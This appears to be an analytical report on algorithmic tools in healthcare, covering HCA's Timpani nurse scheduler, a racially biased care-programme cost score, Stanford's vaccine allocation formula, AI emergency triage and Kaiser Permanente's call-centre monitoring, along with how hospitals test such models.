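HCA reported in 2025 that nurses who asked not to work on a particular day got that day off 98% of the time. It told Wired that Timpani schedules nurses to work on 1% of these "red days" on average. Barker, who works at an HCA psychiatric centre in Missouri, said that within a year of Timpani's introduction essentially every nurse there had been scheduled to work on a red day, which had previously been unheard of.

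Both statements could be true. If each nurse asks for four red days a month, that is 40 requests over ten months. At a refusal rate of 1%, about a third of nurses would have had at least one request refused (1 − 0.99^40, if refusals are independent). For 95% of nurses to have had a refusal, the rate would need to be about 7%. Unless nurses at Barker's centre ask for far more red days than this, either the centre's refusal rate is much higher than HCA's average or "essentially every nurse" is an exaggeration. HCA could resolve this by publishing the rate for each hospital.

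Retzloff's complaint is about requests to work specific shifts, which HCA's 98% figure doesn't cover. Over four months she asked for 50 specific 12-hour shifts, about three a week, and more than half the time the software assigned her different ones, often on consecutive days. A hospital can respect almost every red day and still refuse most requests of this kind.

#### Experience

Schlosser's paper, as quoted in Wired, also reports that over 98% of schedules "include a mix of skill and experiences", a separate figure from the 98% of days off. Retzloff described recent shifts that she worked alongside four junior nurses. By her account, the sickest patients waited longer for care because she was busy helping those nurses with milder cases.

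Retzloff has ten years of bedside experience. A shift with her and four junior nurses might count as a mix, depending on how HCA defines the term. The percentage also refers to schedules, and a monthly schedule covers about 60 shifts, so a schedule could pass even if some of its shifts did not. A more useful measure would be the share of shifts that, after swaps and sick calls, had at least a set number of experienced nurses.

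#### Short shifts and long runs

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, added more complaints in November 2026. It drew on focus groups and a workshop with nurses. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's story on the research, reports that nurses said the program made them work six shifts in a row. A Chinese news digest, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), also mentions ignored leave requests and a schedule that left an intensive care unit severely short of staff.

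*AI Comes for Nursing* opens with Susan, a nurse who can find nobody able to override the scheduling system. She is a fictional composite based on what participants described, so her story can't be checked as an individual case.

A fixed rule should easily prevent six shifts in a row, so HCA could explain how Timpani might have allowed them. Perhaps the rule only penalized such schedules, and the software produced one despite the penalty. A scheduler that builds each month separately could also place three shifts at the end of one month and three at the start of the next without detecting a violation in either. Nothing published shows whether Timpani did this.

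The allegation of understaffing is the most serious and the hardest to assess. Nurses can see that a shift is short, but not whether the cause was a low forecast, too few nurses on the unit's payroll, or colleagues calling in sick. National Nurses United argues that HCA should simply hire more nurses. If the union is right, part of what nurses blame on Timpani comes from the hiring budget, and better software would not fix it.

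Wired also reported complaints about a scheduling tool at Rayus Radiology, an imaging chain, that was built on the same Palantir platform, Foundry. Internal documents described requests linked to the wrong patients and tests that didn't match doctors' orders. Rayus said the broad characterisations did not fairly reflect its safeguards. Staff can check for these errors against a doctor's order, which they can't do for an understaffed Sunday roster. The complaints are also poor evidence about Timpani, because HCA and Rayus each supply their own data and rules.

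#### Effects on staff and patients

Each side also claims effects that its evidence can't establish. Schlosser wrote that Timpani had reduced HCA's reliance on costly contract nurses and increased retention. Barker claims that several colleagues quit over Timpani and that workplace injuries rose in its first 12 months at the centre. HCA may have used fewer contract nurses anyway as the pandemic eased, and a few violent patients can raise the number of injuries at one psychiatric centre. Some nurses say Timpani may have harmed patients, but the published accounts describe delayed care and no confirmed injury.

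HCA is well placed to measure Timpani's effects because it introduced the system in waves, and about 60 of its 190 locations still don't use it. It could compare nurses per patient, resignations, injuries and deaths at hospitals that had just started using Timpani with those at hospitals still waiting, much as the evaluation of Kaiser Permanente's deterioration alert did. This would provide far better evidence than either side has now.

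### Who can change a schedule

HCA's early accounts described an important role for local managers. When her team asked about possible machine errors, Chesaney Leach, a nursing director in Tennessee, assured them that she would review the schedules herself. HCA's magazine presented this as part of a successful rollout of the system.

Managers used that power more than HCA had hoped. Schlosser told KFF in May 2026 that Timpani was "a little bit of a cautionary tale". He said its rules didn't account for the personal relationships between nurse leaders and their teams, or the arrangements those leaders had made to keep staff during and after the pandemic. Leaders edited the schedules to look more like their own, so HCA lost some of the time savings and the benefit of spreading staff more evenly. He still expects the system to solve the problem in the long term.

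Nurses told Wired that some managers could edit schedules at first, but now must flag problem shifts to a team at HCA's headquarters in Nashville, which reviews appeals without speaking to the people involved. Retzloff and Barker estimate that when an appeal fails, attempts to swap the shift succeed only about half the time. Barker had to delay a long-planned doctor's appointment after struggling to trade a red day.

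National Nurses United had already made the broader claim, in *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), that the software took staffing decisions away from local managers and gave them to a centralised office. The union's *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, from August, calls the office "anonymous".

HCA says that nursing leaders make the final decisions. A spokesperson for its Mission Hospital in North Carolina said in Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC’s Mission Hospital* (2026) that the tool "does not independently make scheduling decisions or use patient data". That doesn't contradict the nurses' account. If people in Nashville approve or reject every appeal, humans make the final decisions, but a nurse's own manager may not be one of them. The statement about patient data probably doesn't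 cover all patient data, because forecasting how busy a unit will be requires at least a count of its patients.

The union treats Timpani and HCA Inspire as the same product, which is wrong or at least unproven. Mission uses Inspire, but its spokesperson says it does not use Timpani. The confusion is understandable because HCA's own magazine describes Timpani's mobile version as part of the Inspire app, and a Mission nurse said the name Timpani appears in the app's updates and error messages.

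One argument for a central team is that it sees every unit's schedule, so it can spot a local manager who gives friends the best weekends. HCA also says that Timpani makes scheduling more equitable, which it can't do if every manager restores the old pattern. But a reviewer in Nashville may not know that the only other experienced nurse on a Sunday is new to the unit's equipment, and won't learn it from an appeal form that has no field for it.

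The edits also helped reveal problems with the forecasts and with the managers. The Sunday forecast may be too low if managers across many hospitals keep adding a nurse to Sunday shifts, while edits that mostly move one favoured nurse off weekends may be a sign of favouritism. If managers can't edit schedules, neither pattern will appear in the data, and the share of schedules they accept unchanged will rise even if the schedules are no better. HCA could instead let managers make changes immediately, require a short reason, and have the central team look for patterns afterwards.

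Denied appeals can also leave shifts short-staffed. A nurse whose appeal is denied and who cannot find a swap may call in sick, and the hospital then has a few hours to find a replacement instead of a few weeks.

The union at Barker's centre, which has about 500 nurses, has filed a grievance arguing that HCA does not honour scheduling preferences enough. According to Wired, the grievance will probably go to arbitration. Arbitration could produce some of the missing evidence if the arbitrator sees how many requests nurses made and how many HCA granted before and after Timpani was introduced.

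### The lawsuit over deleted data

In July 2026 Angelique Russell, a former data science manager at HCA, sued the company, alleging that it fired her in retaliation for raising concerns about Timpani. Bot Mutiny reports that she also accuses HCA of routinely deleting data that the tool uses to build schedules. She says the deletions prevented audits of how well the tool worked and may have broken several healthcare laws. When Wired published its investigation, HCA had not formally responded in court, and Russell declined to comment. No court is known to have ruled on her claims.

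The deletions, if they happened, would matter a great deal, because a finished roster shows very little about the reasons behind it. If a unit needed ten nurses on a Sunday and had eight, for example, the roster alone might not explain the shortage.

| Possible cause | Record needed to confirm it |
|---|---|
| The software forecast a need for eight | The forecast as it stood when the software built the schedule |
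| It forecast ten, but only eight nurses were available | The staff list, leave and requests at that time |
| Ten were available, but it put cost or preferences first | The weights and the original schedule |
| A manager or the central team removed two nurses | A log of edits with names and times |
| Two nurses called in sick | Attendance records |

The remedy differs in each case, from correcting the forecast to hiring more nurses. An auditor with only the roster and attendance records can confirm the last cause but can't tell the first four apart. Today's data can't replace the missing records, because the forecast will have changed since the schedule came out and nurses may have changed their preferences.

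Even if a hospital deletes a sepsis model's scores, researchers can often recalculate them from patient records, as Wong and colleagues did when they compared two versions of Epic's model. A nurse schedule is harder to reconstruct because it depends on requests and staff availability that may exist only in the scheduling system.

Companies can have ordinary reasons for deleting old data, such as storage costs or employees' privacy. HCA could address both concerns by keeping a copy of each schedule's inputs for a fixed period, with names replaced by codes. The union says HCA has also rejected its requests for information about the technology. If both allegations are correct, neither HCA's data scientists nor the nurses' union could check how the tool was performing.

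### Scoring how much nursing each patient needs

A roster determines how many nurses come to work. Hospitals may also use software to estimate each patient's acuity, meaning how much nursing the patient needs, so that managers can divide patients fairly or call in help. Eight patients who can walk and feed themselves may need less of a nurse's time than three who can't.

Some scoring tools add up points using fixed criteria that experts chose, while others learn patterns from past records. Wells and Park make this distinction in their inventory of nursing AI and leave out fixed scores such as the Braden scale, which rates a patient's risk of pressure sores. The distinction matters for oversight because a nurse can recalculate a fixed score by hand and see which item is wrong. With a learned score, she may be able to say only that it doesn't match her patient.

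Wells and Park also cite a 2024 survey by National Nurses United. In its headline, the union said that AI "degrades and undermines patient safety". The survey is good evidence of what its respondents think, but it can't show whether a nurse's assessment of a patient or the software's is right when the two differ, since the nurse may be overworked and the software may be missing much of what she did.

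The software can miss work when nurses chart late. Suppose a hospital sets its night staffing at 15:00 from what nurses have entered in the record. On a ward with 20 patients, five have got worse since noon and each has needed two extra hours of care, but their nurses have been too busy to write it down. The software misses ten hours of work, nearly a 12-hour shift for one nurse, on the ward that most needs another nurse. The nurses catch up on their charting by 19:00, so someone who checks the score against the completed record the next day may not see why it was wrong at 15:00.

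Some nursing work is never recorded, such as calming a confused patient or explaining a diagnosis to a family. Software that estimates workload from recorded tasks is therefore using a proxy, and it will underestimate the work on wards where much of it is conversation. Park and Newbold worry about staffing tools that cut labour cost within limits on recorded indicators. Their concern applies here because leaving out the hours needed for unrecorded work would look like a saving.

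Software that learns from past staffing could also recommend too few nurses for wards that have been short-staffed. If a ward needs 120 hours of nursing per shift but has had only nine nurses working 12 hours each, the records contain 108 hours of care. A model trained to predict hours delivered will recommend nine nurses. If the ward then often runs with eight because of sickness, the next version may recommend even fewer. This feedback loop is hypothetical, and a hospital could avoid it by training the model on wards it knows had enough staff.

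Nurses need a way to correct a score, and a hospital should keep both the original and the correction. Otherwise, nurses may come to accept wrong scores, as staff sometimes defer to clinical alerts. But a nurse who wants help has a reason to rate her patients as needing more care, and a manager with a tight budget has a reason to rate them as needing less. To find out whose ratings are more accurate, a hospital could have an observer time the care given to a random sample of patients, note what the nurses had to leave undone, and compare the total with the score at the time managers set the staffing.

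## Queues ranked by the wrong measure: care programmes, vaccines and emergency triage

Nursing workload scores help a hospital divide its staff among patients already in its beds. Other scores determine who gets a scarce service, and they can rank the wrong people first even when every prediction is accurate.

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

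### How equal cost can hide unequal illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examines a widely used risk-scoring tool at a large academic hospital. It compares 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using risk scores from 2013 to 2015 and the patients' diagnoses, test results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients for its care programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

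The tool used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict the cost of their care the next year. Race was not an input. The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to have average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

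Suppose each chronic condition costs $3,000 a year to treat in patients who can easily get to appointments, and $2,400 in patients who miss some because they lack transport or can't leave work. The programme takes everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000.

| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost | Gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy access to care | 4 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Poor access to care | 4 | $9,600 | No |
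| Poor access to care | 5 | $12,000 | Yes |

Even if the software predicted all three costs exactly, patients with poor access would still have to be sicker than other patients to get a place.

In the hospital's data, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients may all contribute. Leaving race out of the inputs didn't prevent the problem, just as removing socio-economic data didn't equalise waits at the double-booked clinic.

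#### The size of the gap

To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* presents this as the result of fixing the algorithm, but a real fix would probably change less. The simulation compared patients by their recorded illnesses, whereas a real model would have to predict them. It also moved only Black patients up, so sick White patients below the cut-off stayed below it.

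The researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, each with a different target, and these are a better guide. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
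| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Having the model predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that expects the programme to save money. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they did it.

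Predicted illness is also a proxy, because extra nursing does not always help the sickest patients most. Health systems assume that it does, much as the Chicago hospital assumed that patients with short expected stays would benefit most from a case manager.

Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of patients at random from each band of risk scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. A doctor considering one patient at a time has no easy way to notice that Black patients across the hospital need to be sicker to get the same score.

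#### The developer's response

The researchers contacted the tool's developer only after finishing their analysis. The developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and found the same problem. At equal risk scores, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients.

The two sides then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the same inputs and training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, which is strong evidence that the target caused most of the bias. But the 84% comes from a test on the developer's data, and adding the change to the product was still a goal when the article appeared.

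### Stanford's vaccine formula

Obermeyer saw the same mistake in how Stanford Medicine distributed its first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. He told the San Francisco Chronicle that both hospitals had asked an algorithm "to answer the wrong question". Stanford's algorithm was much simpler: a points formula with no machine learning, in which its designers chose every rule.

Only seven of Stanford's more than 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors in training, were on the list for the first 5,000 vaccine doses. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reports that one trainee said hospitals had asked residents to intubate patients, a procedure that puts a breathing tube down the throat and can expose the doctor to the virus. According to the residents' letter to Stanford's leaders, senior staff who had worked from home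 since March were selected instead (Michigan Public, 2020).

The AI Incident Database describes a score with three parts and a maximum of 3.48:

score = age points + job points + points from state health guidelines

Staff aged 65 and over or 25 and under got points for age. Most residents fall between these two age groups. Insight's *The Vaccine Rollout's Known Knowns and More* adds that the age points rose with age and easily outweighed those for exposure.

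BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) lists three job-based measures: the prevalence of COVID-19 and the percentage positive in a person's role and department, and the role's share of all COVID-19 tests at the hospital. BigDATAwire found the first two oddly similar and questioned whether the third reflected risk. A group can account for many tests just because it is large. If 4,000 clerks took 400 tests and 200 respiratory therapists took 100, the clerks' share would be four times the therapists', even though the therapists took five times as many tests per person.

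#### Two employees

*3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) compares a 68-year-old chief clinician who sees patients remotely with residents who meet dozens of COVID-19 patients a day. The points in this table are invented and are not Stanford's actual weights.

| | Clinician, 68, working remotely | Resident, 29, on a COVID-19 ward |
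|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Job | 0.4 | 0 |
| State guidelines | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.1 | 0.8 |

The resident gets no points for her job because she rotates between units and has no fixed "location" in the staff records. An email obtained by Palo Alto Online gave this and the residents' age as reasons for their low scores (*Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2020).

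If the hospital corrects her record and gives her 1.0 for the ward, her total rises to 1.8, still below the clinician's 2.1. With these weights, she moves ahead only if the hospital also removes his 0.4 for a department he no longer visits, which reduces his total to 1.7.

The formula also added risks that should have been multiplied. A person's risk of dying from an infection caught at work is roughly:

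chance of exposure × chance of infection if exposed × chance of death if infected

If any of these is close to zero, so is the result, but in a points formula a clinician with almost no exposure still gets full points for age. Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist writing in Insight, suggests that a resident in the emergency department might be 100 times as likely to be exposed as a colleague at home. That would cancel out the difference in the risk of death between an infected 30-year-old and an infected 70-year-old. Her exposure figures are rough guesses, but if they are about right, even a hospital that cared only about preventing staff deaths had no clear reason to put residents last.

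#### Who noticed, and what Stanford changed

The residents wrote in a letter of 17 December that the hospital's leaders had learned of the error two days earlier and had not fixed it. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, declined to tell The Stanford Daily whether that was true (*Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*, 2020). He said that people had mistaken draft lists meant for review for final ones, and that the hospital began correcting them on the 17th. If so, the hospital had planned a check, but the lists went out before anyone had finished it.

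On Friday the 18th, residents protested at the event celebrating the first vaccinations. Stanford apologised and began vaccinating people that evening on a first-come, first-served basis. By Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received a dose. The hospital dropped the formula and asked department heads to name the staff at highest risk. Its revised plan grouped workplaces into three levels of exposure. Division chiefs and other leaders decided that faculty on the original list would wait until all front-line residents had been vaccinated.

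Mary Leonard, who chairs the paediatrics department, gave the most useful explanation of how the fault escaped notice. The formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, she wrote, but leaders did not realise that almost none would be in the first 5,000. The ranking could therefore look reasonable to anyone who checked only the first 10,000 as a whole. Her account also suggests that most residents did not score zero overall, since a zero would have put them near the very end of the list.

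A count of the selected staff by job would have exposed the problem in minutes. Stanford expected nearly 25,000 doses by the end of the year. If it had that many eligible staff, a random draw of 5,000 would have included about 260 residents and fellows, but the formula selected seven. Andrew Beam of Harvard told Ross and Brodwin that the developers may have skipped such a test because they understood every factor in the formula. Knowing the rules isn't enough to predict how they will combine across thousands of people, some of whom have missing or outdated records.

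Karen Hao, who reported on the formula for MIT Technology Review, said in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents took part in the decision and staff had no way to give feedback on the result. Many of the other hospitals she contacted ranked staff by department alone. UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco put everyone who worked in its COVID-19 units and emergency rooms, including cleaners, in the same priority group. Just over half of its first 896 vaccine recipients were nurses and residents. A rule based on department ignores differences in age but makes it easier to predict who will benefit.

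### Under-triage and over-triage in emergency departments

Emergency patients can't wait for a hospital to revise its list over a weekend. Under-triage means giving a patient a lower priority than they need, and over-triage means giving them a higher one. If a hospital divides patients into urgent and non-urgent, the rates are:

under-triage rate = urgent patients given low priority ÷ all urgent patients

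over-triage rate = non-urgent patients given high priority ÷ all non-urgent patients

The under-triage rate is 1 minus sensitivity, and the over-triage rate is 1 minus specificity. Over-triage affects other patients as well as staff. If a false alarm takes up half an hour of the only free doctor's time and six people are waiting, they wait a combined three hours longer.

*AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* systematic review of 27 studies. Across four studies of critical illness in adults, the models had a pooled AUROC of 0.87. In four direct comparisons, their AUROC was 0.07 to 0.12 higher than that of conventional triage. The review estimates that for every 10,000 emergency visits, the algorithms could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness and would add 45 to 120 false alarms.

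The next table applies figures near the middle of those ranges to an invented department in which 200 of 10,000 patients are critically ill.

| | Usual triage | With the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill, given high priority | 140 | 165 |
| Critically ill, given low priority | 60 | 35 |
| Not critically ill, given high priority | 1,470 | 1,552 |
| Under-triage rate | 30% | 17.5% |
| Over-triage rate | 15% | 15.8% |

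Yesil's warning that the extra false alarms could overload trauma bays and exhaust staff seems overstated. A department with 200 visits a day takes 50 days to reach 10,000 visits, so it would have only one or two extra false alarms a day. In the example, staff deal with about three more false alarms for each additional case they find. Lowering the threshold of the Deterioration Index at Yale New Haven required about 25 checks for each additional case.

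The definition of over-triage can also change how an algorithm appears to compare with usual triage. Some evaluations divide the over-triaged patients by everyone given high priority, instead of by all non-urgent patients. By that measure, the over-triage rate in the example is 91% with usual triage and 90% with the algorithm. A hospital comparing two products needs to check that both vendors used the same formula.

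The bigger weakness is that the benefit is a modelled estimate. Results varied greatly between studies, and almost all of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance (I² = 94.4%). Most of the models had not been tested on patients from elsewhere, and few studies reported calibration properly. Overrides would also reduce the benefit. If nurses rejected half of the algorithm's correct upgrades in the example, triage would catch about 12 additional cases instead of 25.

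Successful treatment can distort these rates, just as it distorts the measured accuracy of alerts. Researchers often judge who was urgent by checking afterwards who died or went to intensive care. A patient with a severe allergic reaction who receives adrenaline within minutes and goes home that evening would therefore count as over-triaged. Having clinicians review a sample of records without seeing the outcomes would avoid this, though it takes time and reviewers may disagree.

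The review also covered triage by phone or video, which shortened the time to clinical assessment by 15% to 40%. With digital routing, the share of patients who left without being seen fell by 2 to 8 percentage points. These gains may matter as much as better detection, because a hospital can't treat a critically ill patient who has left.

### Messages and calls at Kaiser Permanente

Patients who write or phone also join a queue, sorted by someone who can't see them. Kaiser Permanente uses an AI system to categorise patients' messages. According to Kaiser's website, as quoted by National Nurses United (2024), the system helps regional staff resolve about a third of messages before they reach a doctor's inbox.

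Nurses told the union that messages diverted from doctors go to medical assistants, who decide whether a registered nurse should see them. Heather Aguirre, a charge nurse in Napa, asked what the algorithm looks for and objected that medical assistants have no training in triage. She wants nurses to review messages first.

Kaiser's figure measures how much work doctors avoid, not how many urgent messages go to the wrong person. If a patient writes that her "heartburn" is worse when she climbs stairs, a medical assistant may treat it as a request for antacids, while a nurse may suspect heart disease. Kaiser could measure under-triage by having nurses reread a random sample of diverted messages. The sample would need to be large, because even if nurses read 300 messages and found no mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

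The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports complaints about software that monitors nurses who answer advice and triage calls. Seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticise those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call, and that call length counts towards monthly performance scores. They also described software that predicts whether they are being unproductive and AI that rates their empathy and tone of voice.

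Raquel Alvarez Sanchez, a nurse and union steward, once stayed on the line for over an hour with a suicidal man until police reached him. She said she had attended meetings where managers found that a colleague had done everything right except keep the call under 15 minutes. Another nurse, fearing a reprimand, cut short a conversation with an elderly woman who had just learned she was dying.

Kaiser told The Markup that it "does not use Average Handle Time to assess agent performance" or enforce limits on call length. It said that its call-centre tools support quality assurance and have human oversight, but declined to give details of its internal systems. This contradicts the nurses' accounts, which are first-hand and consistent but come from only seven of about 1,000 call-centre nurses, whose union was about to negotiate a contract. Copies of the monthly scores, with an explanation of how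 Kaiser calculates them, could resolve the disagreement.

How Kaiser measures call length would also affect which calls nurses feel pressure to shorten. Sanchez worried that her long call would distort her average for weeks. If a nurse takes 600 calls a month and they usually last 12 minutes, a single 65-minute call raises her monthly average by only about five seconds. But if a fifth of her calls involve complicated problems and take 20 minutes each, her average rises by more than a minute and a half. A nurse who regularly gets more of these calls than her colleagues would look slow every month.

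A nurse rushing to finish a call may miss a symptom, or may send the caller to the emergency department because that is faster than asking more questions. A short call could reflect either mistake or efficient work. To test whether shorter calls are safe, Kaiser could check how many callers advised to stay at home were admitted to hospital within three days, and how many callers sent to an emergency department needed no urgent treatment.

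## How the failures were found, and which checks have evidence behind them

Kaiser could use records it already holds to test whether short calls are safe, but someone has to decide to run the test. In most of the documented failures, the people who checked had neither built nor sold the software.

| Case | Problem | Who noticed | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | Missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan | University researchers | 2021, at least four years into hospital use | Epic released version 2, but many hospitals kept version 1 |
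| Michigan's sepsis alerts in 2020 | Alerts surged | Ward nurses | Within four weeks of the first COVID-19 patient | The hospital paused the alerts |
| Pennsylvania cancer mortality model | Missed more deaths during the pandemic | Staff running a routine check | After the decline had begun | Researchers published the results in 2022 |
| Autoimmune disease alert | Stopped receiving test results | The team reading its daily count | Almost at once | Staff processed patients by hand for eight weeks |
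| Care-programme cost score | Ranked sicker Black patients too low | Outside researchers | 2019, from scores dating back to 2013 | The developer tested a new target |
| Stanford's vaccine formula | Seven residents and fellows among the first 5,000 doses | Residents | Within days | Stanford dropped the formula |
| Chicago length-of-stay model | Would have sent help to richer patients | The hospital's own analysts | Apparently before use | Analysts added fairness checks |
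| BioButton at UC Davis | Vague alerts, no clear advantage | Nurses and the hospital | During a pilot of about a year | The hospital dropped it |
| Bradford command centre | No measurable effect on safety or length of stay | Academic evaluators | About four years after opening | The hospital kept it |
| HCA's Timpani | Alleged understaffing and refused requests | Nurses and their union | In public by 2026, three years after launch | HCA disputes the claims |

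Front-line staff mostly caught faults that affected them directly. Michigan's nurses had to answer the extra alerts, and Stanford's residents were left off the list. They noticed these problems within days or weeks, without needing any data. But ward staff had no way to notice the sepsis cases that Epic's model never flagged. Researchers found those only by matching the model's scores to patients' outcomes, years after hospitals had adopted it.

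Davis and colleagues expect users to sometimes notice a failing tool before performance monitoring detects the problem. Users can also tell when a model is no longer useful even though its accuracy hasn't dropped.

Whether a complaint gets settled depends largely on the records available to check it. Nurses in Michigan said alerts had surged, and researchers confirmed this by counting them. HCA nurses in Florida and Missouri say their shifts are understaffed, and they may be just as right. But the company holds the forecasts and original schedules that would confirm or refute this, if those records still exist.

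As far as the published accounts show, no regulator, accreditor or incident-reporting system uncovered any of these ten problems. But the list is a skewed sample, because researchers work mostly at large teaching hospitals and the list can't include failures that nobody noticed.

### Testing on a hospital's own patients

ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, helps run a national survey that asks hospitals whether they test their predictive models. These are the 2024 answers from hospitals that use such models.

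| | Tested at least some models | Tested all or most | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

A widely reported study of the 2023 survey gave much lower figures. The University of Minnesota, where some of the research team worked, reported 61% for accuracy testing and 44% for bias testing. Most of the apparent jump comes from a difference in which hospitals the two analyses count as testing their models. In ONC's own analysis of 2023, 80% of hospitals tested at least some models for accuracy and 63% tested all or most, so the Minnesota figures seem to be based on the stricter "all or most" definition. By that definition, accuracy testing rose from 63% to 71% in a year and bias testing from 44% to 57%, a real but moderate improvement.

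The "don't know" answers are more worrying than the rest. If they are counted in the same totals, only about 3% of hospitals said they did not test for accuracy. The survey goes to whoever knows most about the hospital's computer systems, usually the chief information officer, and about one in seven of those people couldn't say whether anyone had tested for accuracy. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluation, which could mean that review is thorough or that each group assumes another is doing it. Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey, and those that test their models may have been more willing to answer.

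Local testing was also more common for models of inpatient risk than for those used in billing or outpatient follow-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The care-programme score was an outpatient tool, and its bias went unnoticed for years.

Local testing has the best record of any check here. It exposed the weakness of Epic's first model and showed that one threshold can't work for every hospital. But the result depends on what the hospital compares. The care-programme score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so it would have passed an ordinary bias test, which checks whether errors differ between groups. The researchers found the problem only because they compared how sick Black and White patients with the same score were.

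Staff time is the main burden of testing. If each test took as long as Stanford's audits, a hospital with ten models would need about 575 hours to test them all, or roughly a third of one full-time employee's year. ONC found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test.

Small hospitals also have few patients to test models on. To measure a sepsis model's sensitivity to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs around 92 sepsis cases if the true figure is about 60%. If 5% of admissions involve sepsis, a large hospital with 40,000 admissions a year collects that many in less than three weeks. A rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year needs 22 months, and by then the model may have drifted. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals could pool their data through regional health information exchanges, which already pass records between hospitals. Pooling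 would provide enough cases, but it could hide a fault confined to one hospital.

### Silent trials

A test on old records can still overstate how well a model works, because old records are tidier than live ones. Corbin, Maclay and colleagues measured this effect at Stanford in *DEPLOYR* (2023). They built 12 models that predict, when a doctor orders a blood test, whether the result will be abnormal, and trained them on data from 2015 to 2021 in the hospital's research database. The models then ran silently on live data from 11 January to 15 February 2023, making a prediction each time a doctor signed an order.

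All 12 models had a lower AUROC on live data than on old records. The drop averaged about 0.05 and ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium. For half of the models, the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain their drop. If Stanford had required an AUROC of at least 0.75, nine models would have qualified on old records and seven on live data.

Corbin and colleagues list three likely causes: drift since the training period, mismatches between the two databases, and data that seemed available in the old records but wasn't available when the model made its prediction. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 9:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 10:00. If the research database files the result under 9:00, a test on old records will let the model use it for a 9:30 prediction, although in live use the result wouldn't be available until 10:00.

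Laboratory results showed within hours or days whether these models were right, an advantage many hospital models lack. Where outcomes take months to emerge, a silent trial has to last at least that long. Because staff don't see the output, a silent trial also can't show whether they will act on alerts or be worn down by them. It wouldn't have exposed the care-programme score's poor choice of target either.

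Computing for the five weeks cost less than $300, but the staff were expensive. Corbin and colleagues say that a hospital needs engineers to connect the data, data scientists to evaluate the models, specialists in the record system and network security staff. Few rural hospitals have such a team. But most buy their models rather than build them, and hospitals can test purchased models silently too, as the Boston hospitals did with the standard version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. A small hospital could make a silent period a condition of purchase and ask the vendor to report the results.

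### Randomised and staged rollout

Accuracy figures can't show whether patients are better off. The Barnes-Jewish trial found no clear effect on intensive care transfers, while the CONCERN trial found fewer deaths, and nobody could have predicted either result from an AUROC. Both trials assigned the alerts at random, so the groups being compared were similar on average at the start in how sick the patients were, how enthusiastic the staff were, and every other factor, including those nobody had recorded.

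Randomisation can also test whether software works when it has no accuracy to measure. A nurse roster isn't right or wrong in the way a sepsis prediction is. But a hospital chain that introduces a scheduler in waves, as HCA did, can choose the order of hospitals at random and compare those that have the scheduler with those that don't yet.

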